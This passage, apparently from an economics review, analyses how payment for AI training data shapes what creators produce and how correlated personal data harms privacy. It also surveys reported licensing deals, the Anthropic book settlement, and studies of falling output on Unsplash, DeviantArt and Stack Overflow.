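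Similarity between works only affects who bears the shortfall. It does not cause the overall shortfall, because the developer accounts for similarity when it sets prices. The pattern has exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, a highly imitative creator's effort in the market is 0.036, above the efficient level of 0.020, because the more original creator has cut back and left a gap. In another, an imitator depends so heavily on the shared convention that her work is useful only for cancelling it out, and she puts in slightly less than half the efficient effort.

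The model also assumes that originality makes work more accurate. This fits a reporter who checks a story that everyone else has copied better than it fits an experimental novelist, whose book may be original without helping a chatbot answer questions.

### The curse of precision

Dai and colleagues then model the market over time. The developer holds stocks of original and derivative work, which both lose value as language and facts change, so it has to keep buying. Derivative creators use the developer's model in their work and rely on it more as it improves. This increases the error they share, so the developer learns less from each additional piece of their work.

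The developer pays everyone the same price. Suppose another piece of derivative work has become worthless to it, while a unit of original work is worth at most 1. At a price of *p*, the developer gains at most 1 − *p* on each original unit and loses *p* on each derivative one. With *O* original and *C* derivative creators selling, it can avoid a loss only if

*p* ≤ *O* / (*O* + *C*)

The price therefore cannot exceed the proportion of sellers who are original. If one seller in ten is original, the developer will pay no more than 0.1 for work that may be worth 1. Offering more lowers the proportion of original sellers, because the model assumes that derivative creators respond more strongly to a higher price.

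If original creators can earn more elsewhere, they leave. The developer can still buy unlimited derivative work, but the model's precision then has a ceiling, *K*, because derivative works share an error. Let that error have a variance of 1 before AI adds to it, and let *λ* measure how much a better model increases the variance. The ceiling solves *K*(1 + *λK*) = 1. If nobody copies the model, *λ* is 0 and the ceiling is 1. If *λ* is 2, the ceiling falls to 0.5. The shared error never averages out, so it would limit precision even without AI, and copying the model lowers the limit further.

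The paper calls this the curse of precision. It differs from "model collapse," the damage from training a model on its own output, because here the developer keeps buying fresh work from people and still gets stuck.

The result depends on several assumptions, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge the most important one, that the developer pays every creator the same price. If it could pay original creators more than derivative ones, it would, and the original creators would stay. The argument for a single price is that originality is hard to verify when a developer buys in bulk. But the originality penalty applies to a developer that knows how original each creator is and sets each creator's price individually, so the two results describe different buyers. In practice, a developer can easily pay the *Financial Times* more than it pays a forum, but paying one forum user more than another for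 a fresher insight is much harder.

The developer in the model is also short-sighted. It maximises profit at each moment and ignores how losing creators will later harm its AI. A patient firm would pay extra to keep them. Dai and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that the threat of rivals makes distant profits uncertain, but a developer that expects to survive for ten years should plan further ahead. Finally, AI in the model improves only through purchased human work, which leaves out better training methods and tasks where software can check the answer. The curse of precision is therefore best understood as a warning about buying ordinary writing and images in bulk. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain for all the creators together.

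### Payment that leaves the amount of data unchanged

Ownership rights can also alter a market without changing how much data it supplies. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform such as Shutterstock that sells both photographs and images generated by AI trained on those photographs. Two photographers, one better than the other, use the platform. In the first version of the model, they must allow training on their work to sell there. In the second, they may opt out, and anyone who stays in gets part of the income from the AI images.

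In both versions, both photographers supply training data and the AI images have the same quality and price, but the platform prices the photographs differently. Suppose the weaker photographer needs $1,000 a year to maintain her portfolio. If she isn't paid for training, the platform has to price photographs so that she earns $1,000 from selling them, or she would leave and take her data with her. Once she receives $1,200 from AI images, the platform no longer needs to protect her sales. It raises the price of photographs, customers switch to AI images, and she stays only as a supplier of training data.

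Both photographers earn more under the second version, and total surplus rises because more customers get an image that exactly fits their taste. Customers lose, since the platform charges them everything the AI image is worth to them. The platform also loses if the law forces it to pay, so it might not pay voluntarily. Luo and colleagues find that as AI improves, photographers' sales shrink if the platform pays them and hold steady if it doesn't.

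The photographers in this model decide only whether to stay, and the quality of their pictures is fixed. The model therefore cannot show whether payment would lead them to take better pictures, which is the effect that Dai and colleagues study. It does show that a payment rule can raise creators' incomes without adding to the data. This result also depends on sharing the income equally. If the platform instead paid photographers according to how much their pictures improved the AI, those whose pictures barely helped might earn too little to stay.

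### When someone else's data reveals yours

Personal records often cost almost nothing to create, so a weak incentive to create them matters little. Acemoglu and colleagues examine a different problem, the data externality. When one person sells their data, the sale affects other people whose data are correlated with it.

If the data of two sisters, Alice and Beth, correlate at 0.9, Alice reveals 81% of the variance in Beth's data when she discloses her own exactly, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. If Beth valued full privacy at 100, her remaining privacy is worth about 19.

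Suppose Alice values her privacy at only 30, and a platform would gain 50 from knowing everything about either sister. If the platform buys Alice's data for 30, it gains 50 from what it learns about Alice and 40.5 from what it learns about Beth, which leaves it 60.5 ahead after paying Alice. The payment makes up for Alice's loss of privacy, but Beth loses 81 even though she owns her data and refuses to sell it. The sisters lose 111 in privacy between them and the platform gains 90.5 from the data, so the sale leaves society 20.5 worse off.

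If Alice, Beth and the platform could bargain freely, Coase's argument would work here. Beth would pay Alice up to 81 not to sell her data. The platform would have to offer more than 111 to outbid Beth and cover the 30 that Alice's own privacy is worth to her. It gains only 90.5 from the data, so Alice would not sell. But Beth's data is correlated with that of many strangers as well as her sister's, and she would have to find them all and pay each of them not to sell.

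Low prices can also feed on themselves. In the paper's example with two identical people, each person's data gives a noisy indication of what the platform wants to know. If their data are unrelated, the platform must pay each of them 0.5*v*, where *v* is the value they place on privacy relative to the platform's gain from the same information. With a correlation of 0.9, it pays each about 0.22*v*, so it gets both people's data for less than it would have paid one of them to sell alone. Both people sell as long as

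*v* ≤ 4 / (2 − *ρ*²)²

where *ρ* is the correlation. With no correlation, the limit is 1, which is efficient, because people then sell only if the platform gains at least as much as they lose. At 0.9, the limit is about 2.8. People can end up selling information that they would rather hide, even when hiding it is worth more than twice as much to them as the information is worth to the platform.

This second example relies on Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the platform can steer people to the outcome it prefers. At those low prices, the two people could also both refuse to sell, and neither would then want to sell alone. The first example doesn't need this assumption, because Alice would sell whatever Beth did.

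A low price for data doesn't always mean that too much is sold. If everyone values privacy less than the platform values the information, everyone should sell, and correlation between users' data only shifts money from users to the platform. Harm arises when people who value privacy highly resemble people who don't. In an example with two communities of ten people each, fairly weak correlations between the communities are enough to make the whole market harmful.

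A second platform does not solve the problem either. People benefit from using the same service as everyone else, but a rival can attract some of them because it has fewer similar users whose data would reveal information about them. The split lowers the quality of both services, and welfare can be lower than under monopoly.

### Correlation can help people too

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) shows that too little data can also be shared when data are correlated. In the model, consumers are unsure how much a product is worth to them. An intermediary buys their information, shows everyone the combined results and sells the same results to the producer. Consumers can then make better purchases, but the producer can also charge each of them a price closer to the most she would pay.

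Suppose the product is a new gadget that everyone values equally, and each consumer already has a good idea of its value. A consumer then learns little from other people's data, but the producer can use it to learn almost exactly what she would pay, even if she refuses to share her own. Now suppose the product is a medical treatment that patients need to different degrees, and they all misjudge its risks in the same way. Pooling their information reveals the shared mistake and helps every patient, but the producer can't use the other patients' data alone to learn how much a particular patient needs the treatment.

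The figures below come from the paper's formulas for a very large number of consumers, assuming that a consumer's own information explains 90% of the variation in the gadget's value to her and 20% of the variation in the treatment's value to her.

| Per consumer | Gadget | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Society's gain from sharing | −0.075 | 0.275 |
| Producer pays the intermediary | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intermediary must pay the consumer | 0 | 0.375 |
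| Does the intermediary trade? | Yes | No |

The intermediary trades the harmful data because it gets them for free. Withholding her data would not protect a gadget buyer, so she has no reason to charge. It would protect the patient, because the producer cannot work out her need without her data, and she asks for more than the producer will pay. In this model, data externalities cause too much sharing in the gadget market and too little in the patient's, even though consumers control their own data in both.

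Bergemann and colleagues find that the intermediary prefers to collect anonymous data because the producer then can't set personal prices, so consumers accept less money for their data. As the number of consumers grows, the payment to each one falls towards zero. If individual errors are independent, the total paid to all consumers stays below a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to their number. A person who gives away her data for a free app may therefore care about privacy but have noticed that refusing would change nothing.

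### Protecting people who do not sell

Giving Beth a stronger right over her own data does not affect Alice's sale. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the law should regulate the inference itself. It could forbid certain inferences, or require firms to collect less of the data that reveals information about others. The paper also suggests differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit how much any answer can reveal about one individual. This would help if Alice's record were the only clue to Beth's, but much less if the platform had learned from thousands of people a pattern that also fit Beth.

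Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a trusted mediator that would collect everyone's data and, before passing on the records of willing sellers, remove whatever helped to predict the people who had refused. In their model, this never does worse than either the ordinary market or a ban. But the mediator has to hold Beth's data to know what to remove from Alice's. The scheme also fits advertising better than medicine. Applied strictly, it would stop software from learning anything from one patient's mole that might help diagnose a patient who had opted out.

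A tax on data sales would face similar problems. To set it exactly right, the government would need to know how much each person's data reveals about everyone else, and a flat tax would block harmless sales along with harmful ones. In *Competitive Markets for Personal Data*, Galperti, Liu and Perego (2024) find that even competitive markets in which consumers own their data can fail to maximise welfare, because intermediaries act as gatekeepers of the information. Their proposed solutions include unions that would manage people's data for them.

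*Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) is more favorable to data markets. It studies a shop that sells a product and can then sell the record of the purchase. Without rules, the shop cannot credibly promise to keep the record private. If selling records is banned, the shop loses that income and may charge more for the product. In a data market, the law enforces the shop's promises, so the shop can offer a cheaper version that lets it sell the record and a more expensive version that keeps the record private.

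Which rule suits consumers depends on whether the people who value the product most also suffer most from the use of their data. If they suffer less than others, the market is at least as good as a ban for everyone. If they suffer more, a ban tends to protect them, while the market benefits people who could not have afforded the product without a discount. Dworczak and colleagues call the market a "robust, though imperfect, compromise". But in their model, the shop has only one customer, and her record exposes only her. Their case for the market is persuasive when the harm falls on the person selling the data, but it offers little support when the harm falls on someone else, such as Beth.

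The same gap affects the model by Jones and Tonetti in which consumer ownership came within 0.5% of the best possible outcome. Consumers in the model chose well because each bore the loss of privacy from her own data. If part of that loss falls on relatives and strangers, consumers will sell more than they should, and the 0.5% figure is too optimistic.

### New works and existing records

The two groups of models disagree less than they appear to, because they are about different goods. A new reference article takes weeks to write and usually reveals no one's private information. If a powerful buyer pays a low flat rate for it, the writer puts too little work into it. A location history takes no effort to create but can reveal private information about a whole household, and its owner may sell it too readily because she bears only part of the harm. The right to sell therefore tends to help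 with reference articles, though perhaps not enough, and can do harm with location histories.

Correlation also affects articles and location histories differently. A developer rightly pays less for an article that overlaps with one it already has, because the second article is worth less to it. Selling a location history that overlaps with someone else's reduces that other person's privacy, and nobody compensates them for the loss.

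In the over-sharing models, a firm harms particular people or groups by learning about them and using the knowledge against them, for example by raising prices. A developer that trains software to recognise tumours does not need to do this, so these models, which are built around advertising and pricing, may overstate the harm from many kinds of training. They apply more directly to a chatbot that draws on private messages, or to a firm that uses AI to predict who will fall ill and sells the predictions to insurers.

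Many datasets contain both kinds of good. A collection of genetic records might combine DNA sequences, which reveal something about every patient's relatives, with notes by specialists who spent hours interpreting them. Paying the specialists more could produce better notes without reducing anyone's privacy. If patients could sell their sequences, they would also release information about siblings and children who had never agreed to it. A law that gave the whole collection one ownership right would treat the notes and the sequences alike.

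## Who is paid for training data today, and how much?

AI developers have paid about three cents for a stock photograph, $5,000 for a book, and more than $250 million for five years' use of a newspaper group's articles. They have also trained on vast amounts of material from the open web without paying anyone. Most known prices come from company filings and press reports, because buyers and sellers usually keep their terms secret.

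### What developers pay for

The simplest deals set a price per item. Microsoft pays HarperCollins $5,000 to train on a non-fiction title, and half goes to the author. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also report prices of €0.30 to €2 for a track of independent music and $1 to $4 for a minute of unpublished video. Freepik, a stock-image library, licensed about 200 million pictures for roughly $6 million, or about three cents each. Pricing by the item works when the items are easy to count and worth about the same to the buyer. It usually also requires a publisher or platform to gather the items and negotiate for their creators.

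Larger sums go to the owners of big archives, who sell bulk licences. The developer pays a fixed fee to use a whole collection for a limited time, and the owner can usually license it to others. The figures below come from Quartz and, for Meta, from Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
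| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| Shutterstock | Several large technology firms | $25 million to $50 million per deal |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million a year for three years |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | $5 million to $10 million a year |

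These fees buy more than training data. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) notes that news deals commonly let the developer's chatbot draw on the articles when it answers questions, and give the publisher use of the developer's technology. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its own products, which are worth less than cash to a company that would not otherwise have bought so many.

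Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list OpenAI's contract with News Corp as exclusive and say that exclusivity raises the price. News Corp has since licensed its content to Meta for up to about the same amount per year, so any exclusivity that OpenAI bought must have been narrow. Articles are nonrival, so News Corp can license the same ones to both companies without paying its reporters to write them again.

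Some data needs work before a developer can train on it. Labelling firms such as Scale AI pay people to mark up existing material, for example by outlining the pedestrians in a street scene, and charge developers for the labelled data. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in 2025, but that price doesn't show what a labelled picture costs or what the labellers earn.

Developers also commission data that doesn't exist yet. Mercor finds experts to produce training material for AI laboratories, which typically pay an hourly rate plus a platform fee. In September 2025, Mercor's revenue was running at about $450 million a year, nine times what OpenAI pays News Corp annually. The experts receive only part of that revenue. This is the clearest case of payment increasing the supply of data, because the experts would not have written the material otherwise.

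Many other people receive a free service instead of money. A chatbot's users may let its owner train on their conversations, and Reddit's users give the company rights over their posts. Nobody quotes a price for this exchange, but the sums per person are small. Reddit had about 130 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). If Reddit divided Google's $60 million equally among them, each would get 46 cents a year. Vana, a company that pools personal data from more than a million people, told Axios that a typical contributor receives a few dollars.

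### Two counts of public deals

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly known deals and recorded the buyer, the type of data, the amount and any share for the data's creators. They found no published amount for 57 of the deals, and a mention of revenue sharing with creators in only six. News was the most common type of data, with 26 deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals. The published amounts total $677.3 million, more than a third of which comes from the News Corp contract.

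Jia and colleagues conclude that documented royalties to creators round to zero, but the evidence is thin because only one of the six revenue-sharing deals has a published figure. The table enters that deal as $2,500, the author's share for a single HarperCollins book, regardless of how many books the deal covers. The other five deals add nothing to the total because their amounts are secret. Comparing $2,500 with $677.3 million therefore shows how little the companies disclose and doesn't establish how much creators received.

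The total also has problems. It combines five years of payments to News Corp with one year of payments to Reddit. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits, including the one the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI, in which the developer had no licence. Jia and colleagues also write that Reddit had "banked" $203 million from data licences by early 2024. According to Quartz, that was the total value of contracts lasting two to three years, so Reddit had presumably not yet collected most of the money.

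Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals and found that seven paid the original creators. They say the other 17 rewarded only intermediaries, but their table marks just nine of those as paying creators nothing. The remaining eight include three deals marked "unclear", a partial payment by Shutterstock, which runs a royalty fund for its contributors, and Salesforce's purchase of a software company. Kazlauskas has a commercial interest in the subject as the chief executive of Vana.

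In the two surveys, 8% and 29% of deals pay creators. Much of the gap must come from which deals the researchers chose and how they classified them. *Le Monde*, for example, gives its journalists 25% of its income from AI licences. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count this as paying creators, while Jia and colleagues list a *Le Monde* deal without any revenue share.

Neither collection is a random sample. Companies announce deals when the publicity helps them, or disclose them because they are about to sell shares. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list probably leans towards large, English-language and American deals. A clinic that sells its scans to a start-up without announcing it would appear in neither collection. A list of deals also can't show what fraction of training data developers pay for, since that would require knowing everything they trained on.

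Counting which deals pay creators also groups together people in very different positions. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas treat News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users alike, because neither group gets a share of the licence fee. But the journalists earn salaries, and their employer decides how much reporting to fund, so News Corp could spend the fee on more articles. Reddit's users are volunteers who decide for themselves whether to write, and the fee gives them no new reason to do so.

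The surveys indicate that in publicly disclosed deals, the seller is usually an aggregator or publisher, and the announcement seldom mentions a share for the individuals whose work is being sold.

### Three thousand dollars a book

In July 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement under which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for using pirated books. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 titles at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The settlement is more than twice the total of the published amounts that Jia and colleagues found.

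The settlement's price per book is close to what HarperCollins charges, but HarperCollins sells permission to train on a book in future, while Anthropic paid to end a lawsuit over copies it had taken from pirate websites. The settlement also requires Anthropic to delete those copies. If other courts follow the earlier ruling that let Anthropic train on books it had bought, a developer can buy a copy of a book it wants for perhaps $20, and the author will earn the usual royalty on one sale.

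The amount of the settlement depended on what Anthropic stood to lose at trial. American courts can generally award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful copying. For 482,000 books, the total could be anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion. The payment did not depend on how much a book improved the model, so a bestselling thriller earns the same $3,000 as a forgotten handbook. If buyers and sellers had negotiated over each book separately, they would have agreed on very different prices for the two.

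A settlement like this can still affect the market, because it makes piracy more expensive and buying or licensing more attractive. It does less to increase the supply of new books, because a writer planning one can't reasonably expect a developer to pirate it, get caught and pay a settlement.

### From archives to answers

Since 2024, developers' spending on published content has been moving from training towards retrieval. Rob Kelly, host of the show *Media & the Machine*, has logged 99 content deals. According to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly found that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of deals. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the decline may be smaller than it looks, but recent contracts also suggest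 a shift towards retrieval.

One reason is that news goes stale. A developer can train on a newspaper's archive once, but it has to fetch new stories, such as football results, every day. Another reason is legal. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that the market for training data has been slow to form because nobody wants to set up payments for something a court might soon declare free. Even the US Justice Department, which supports developers on training, has conceded that their legal case is weaker when a chatbot's answer reproduces much of an article.

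Under some of the new contracts, AI companies pay by use. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, signed such a deal with Amazon in 2026 for its Nova model and its Alexa assistant. Google is piloting a program that pays publishers only when it judges that their content contributed "significantly" to an AI answer. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that Google has approached at least dozens of publishers and that the pilot has appealed more to small and mid-sized ones than to large ones. Publishers can leave the pilot at any time.

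Publishers in the pilot see their monthly earnings but not how Google calculated them. If a gardening site earns $900 in September and $600 in October, its owner can't tell whether Google used fewer of its pages, found them less significant or cut the rate. Google decides both how much it has bought and what it will pay. Google calls the pilot an early-stage experiment, and critics suspect it is mainly meant to strengthen the company's legal position.

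Some deals still use flat fees. Meta signed seven multi-year deals in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and People Inc., and Davies reports that Condé Nast has since joined them. An executive at People Inc. called its Meta deal "all-you-can-eat". People Inc. earned $52.7 million from "licensing and other" sources in the third quarter of 2026. It named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors but did not say how much came from either. When a developer pays one fee for unlimited use, outsiders cannot work out how much of it is for training.

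Some publishers would rather get customers than fees from AI companies. Yelp's new deal with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so a person who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can become a lead for Yelp. This arrangement suits businesses with something else to sell, but a site that has only its articles gains little from it.

Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily scrape the web and sell the results to AI developers, investment firms, advertising agencies and even publishers. Pachal cites an estimate that this business is worth about $1 billion and says very little of the money reaches newsrooms. He takes this as proof that a market for content exists. But the scrapers' customers may be paying largely for finding, cleaning and delivering the pages quickly. If publishers could stop the scraping, those customers would pay them something, but probably much less than $1 billion.

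A market for training data therefore now exists for some kinds of data, but barely for others. Laboratories regularly pay experts to produce new material. For existing archives, perhaps a hundred contracts are known, and these often cover retrieval as well as training and sometimes settle a lawsuit. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha*, for instance, settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement, and outsiders can't tell how much of the price is for its articles and how much is for ending the suit. Developers mostly pay nothing for pages that anyone can copy from the open web. Kelly doesn't think demand for training data is over, because people record more of the world every year, from phone videos to footage from cameras in sports arenas. Much of that material has never been on the open web, so developers that want it may have to pay.

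### Who can hold out for more

A publisher that has already paid its reporters gains from almost any fee, because sending the files costs next to nothing. Kelly calls such income "gravy". This helps explain why publishers accept the fees, and why the fees can be far below what the articles cost to produce. A seller must be able to refuse an offer to get a higher fee, and being able to sue helps.

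The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and later licensed its work to Amazon. Kelly thinks it went to court quickly because it already knew what its content was worth, having licensed it to Google for $100 million. Few publishers have that experience or can afford a lawsuit lasting several years. According to Kelly, mid-sized publishers are squeezed because they have neither the lawyers of large publishers nor the advantage of small ones, which mostly want people to discover them.

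Sellers are also in a weaker position when they have little that is unique. Pachal relays the media writer Brian Morrissey's argument that a chatbot needs only one good enchilada recipe, however many websites publish one. If a thousand sites have equally good recipes, each can expect another to accept less, and the price falls towards zero. A site with the only reliable measurements of local river levels would be in a much better position, as long as the developer couldn't copy them without paying.

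Reddit may soon test how much it can gain by refusing to license its data. In July 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reddit was considering whether to renew its expiring contract with Google, because people were using AI search instead of looking through its forums (*AI侵蚀流量*, 2026). Investors would clearly like more licensing, since Reddit's shares fell 21% after it reported second-quarter results without announcing any new data deals, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

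Yet licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. Rijo reports that the revenue category that includes licensing brought in $48 million in the third quarter, about 5% of the company's $895 million. Reddit could survive without Google's $60 million a year, but it would have more trouble replacing the visitors that search engines send. This gives Google leverage over Reddit that is unrelated to the price of data. Those visits have been falling, and Reddit has warned that if the decline continues, its daily users could drop by more than a tenth before the end of the year.

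*Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit also plans to test a login-only version of its site, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it. People who log in and use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, so shutting out casual visitors might lose it a smaller share of that income than of its visitors.

Individual producers are in the weakest position, because the cost of making a deal hardly depends on its size. Suppose a developer spends $50,000 on lawyers, rights checks and file conversion for each contract, and values a stock picture at three cents. A photographer's 5,000 pictures would be worth $150 to the developer. She would need about 1.7 million pictures for their value to equal the cost of the deal. Spread over Freepik's 200 million images, the same $50,000 comes to 0.025 cents per picture.

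Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also say that individual creators fall below the laboratories' thresholds. A photographer can meet the threshold by joining an aggregator, but the aggregator then negotiates the price and decides how much of it to pass on. By their account, Freepik passed nothing on to the people who made the images.

Automatic payment could lower the threshold for getting paid. Google doesn't have to negotiate with each gardening site in its pilot, so it can pay sites that would never have received a contract. But each site's owner has to accept the amount Google offers or leave, and losing one gardening site makes almost no difference to Google.

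## Do people produce less when their work is used without payment?

Training on people's work without paying them reduces the supply of data only if they respond by producing or sharing less. Economists have looked for this response where the treatment of people's work changed suddenly, such as at a photo library that opened its pictures to AI developers and an art site that launched its own image generator. Output usually fell, most often for more than one reason.

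### The photographers on Unsplash

Unsplash is a stock-photo website whose contributors let anyone use their pictures for free, even commercially. In August 2020, it released a dataset covering 25,000 nature photographs, which companies could use to train AI. Unsplash paid the photographers nothing, and they could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts. The dataset held keywords and other descriptions rather than the images, but developers could easily download the images too.

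Far more than 25,000 pictures met Unsplash's criteria for the dataset, and its database returned them in nearly random order. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) could so compare 8,298 photographers who had a picture in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures qualified but happened not to be included. Uploads in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 months before the release. Afterwards, the affected photographers cut their monthly uploads by about 40% relative to the others, according to the 2024 version of the paper. A 2025 revision puts the fall at 37%, or about one picture a month from people who had been uploading three. Few people left altogether. Just under 4% of the comparison accounts had disappeared by May 2023, and the rate among affected photographers was less than one percentage point higher.

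Prolific photographers had more chances of being picked, so before the release the affected photographers uploaded 3.44 pictures a month and the others 1.33. If everyone's uploads had then halved for some unrelated reason, the first group would have lost 1.72 pictures a month and the second 0.67, and the gap of 1.05 would have looked just like the effect in the paper. Peukert and colleagues get similar results when they give prolific photographers less weight. A model of proportional change also gives broadly similar results, though it is sensitive to the heaviest uploaders.

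The most reliable estimate is probably the 22% drop in uploads among photographers with a single picture in the dataset, because they had been uploading about 1.4 pictures a month, close to the comparison group's rate. Photographers with several pictures in the dataset cut their uploads by 45%.

Professionals seem to have reacted more strongly. Photographers with expensive equipment cut their uploads by about 1.2 pictures a month and the others by 0.7, although professionals may have uploaded more to begin with. The overall reduction in uploads also grew, from 34% before August 2022 to 49% afterwards, when people could use Stable Diffusion to generate images on ordinary computers. Nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less, but the timing suggests that they minded more once they could see what AI might do to their trade.

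Peukert and colleagues also followed 1,084 users who posted on Instagram, and found no change there. The photographers were withholding pictures from the website that had given their work away, but they hadn't quit photography or moved their work to Instagram. Withholding pictures reduces the data available to developers, but it doesn't show that anyone took fewer photographs.

The effect on the kind of pictures uploaded is less certain. The 2025 revision found 5% less variety and between 14% and 28% less novelty, judging by photographers' keywords. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, published in 2026 by Esade, the business school of one of the researchers, gives the newest figures, about 4% less variety and only 2.5% more repetition over three years. The newer estimates may be smaller partly because they were measured differently. In the 2025 version, individual photographers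 hardly changed what they photographed, and most of the difference came from changes in who was still uploading.

Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the entire catalogue for commercial AI would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39%. They put this at 386,264 missing pictures over three years, but that is only about an eighth of the three million pictures the library gained. The estimate also assumes that photographers would mind a release of everyone's work as much as they minded being among the few selected. The estimate therefore deserves much less weight than the comparison it is based on.

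### An image generator arrives on DeviantArt

DeviantArt is an online gallery where artists show work, attract followers and find clients. On 11 November 2022 it launched an image generator called DreamUp and included all its members' art in the training data by default. After two days of protest, DeviantArt changed the default to exclude it.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists, whose work an image generator can easily imitate, with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and woodwork. None of them labelled any work as made with AI. After the generator launched, the digital artists published 21% fewer works a month relative to the craft makers.

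That figure comes from a Poisson model, which estimates proportional change. An ordinary regression gives 12%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some artists had closed their accounts before Lin collected the data, so the true fall could be larger. But the craft makers published slightly more after the launch, perhaps because they used DreamUp for ideas or wanted to stand out among the AI images. Their increase would make the digital artists' decline look larger than it was.

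Digital artists had other reasons to worry that autumn, since Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had opened to the public months before. If artists were giving up because AI was taking their clients, they should have posted less everywhere. Lin followed 1,467 artists who also used Instagram, and the digital artists among them posted 24% less on DeviantArt but not significantly less on Instagram. Their works on DeviantArt also drew about as many views as before. Both results suggest they objected to what DeviantArt had done. But the site launched a competitor and claimed the training data on the same day, so nobody can fully separate the two effects.

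The artists didn't hold back their best work in particular, and admired artists cut back about as much as the rest. But the 11% of artists who had adopted AI published 55% to 60% more than before, so a developer that counted only total uploads could easily have missed the decline in human work.

### Questions that programmers stopped posting

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the chatbot's effect. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compares the site with four others that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users mostly live where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then poor at.

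Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% on average relative to these sites, and by about 25% after six months. The true effect may have been larger, because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell the most. ChatGPT was trained on a lot of code in those languages and answered questions about them well, so the pattern fits people switching to a more convenient source of help. People protesting the use of their posts for training would have no obvious reason to cut back on Python in particular.

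Votes per post did not change in the first six months, which suggests that useful posts were disappearing along with poor ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before generative AI to 6.7% three years after ChatGPT's release, while advanced ones rose from roughly 13% to 58%. Chatbots have therefore taken over the easy questions first, but the total has fallen so far that hard questions are disappearing too. If the new mix held until July 2026, programmers posted about 840 advanced questions that month, compared with roughly 14,000 in an average month of 2022.

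Reddit has held up better than Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) finds no fall in requests for information on Reddit in the six months after the launch, and its margin of error rules out a decline of more than 3.4%. *Good Question!* (2026) cites earlier work by Burtch and colleagues, who found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities, and notes that their members have stronger social ties. AI developers train on data from both sites, so being used for training can't by itself explain why activity fell sharply only on Stack Overflow.

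### Searches that end on Google

Google now answers many searches with an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the links. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment, apparently the 2026 one by Agarwal and Sen that *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) cites. The summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%, and users reported no greater satisfaction. A second 2026 experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found fewer visits to publishers and no better experience for users.

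Random assignment matters here because Google chooses which searches get a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that gap could exist because Google shows summaries for questions that a sentence can answer. The experiment avoids this problem and still finds a large effect.

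Most online publishers get most of their income from advertising, so fewer visitors mean less money for reporters. In a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, the median member's visits from Google search were 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. A publisher may take years to respond to such a loss by publishing fewer articles, and it might cut something else first. Losing visitors could plausibly lead publishers to write less, but these studies measure clicks and satisfaction rather than how much publishers write.

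### What payment could fix

These studies do not separate three reasons people produce less: they object to the use of their work, AI output competes with it, and visitors stop coming to the sites where it appears. Payment would affect each of these differently.

Contributors to Unsplash and DeviantArt most likely produce less because they object to how their work is used. If they object because somebody else is making money from it, a fair share might satisfy them, though some would still refuse. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) treats consent and control as conditions that must be met before compensation. Views were more mixed in the interviews in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025). Some workers thought nobody needed their consent because an employer had already paid for the work and owned it. That reasoning doesn't apply to volunteers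 on DeviantArt, who have no such agreement.

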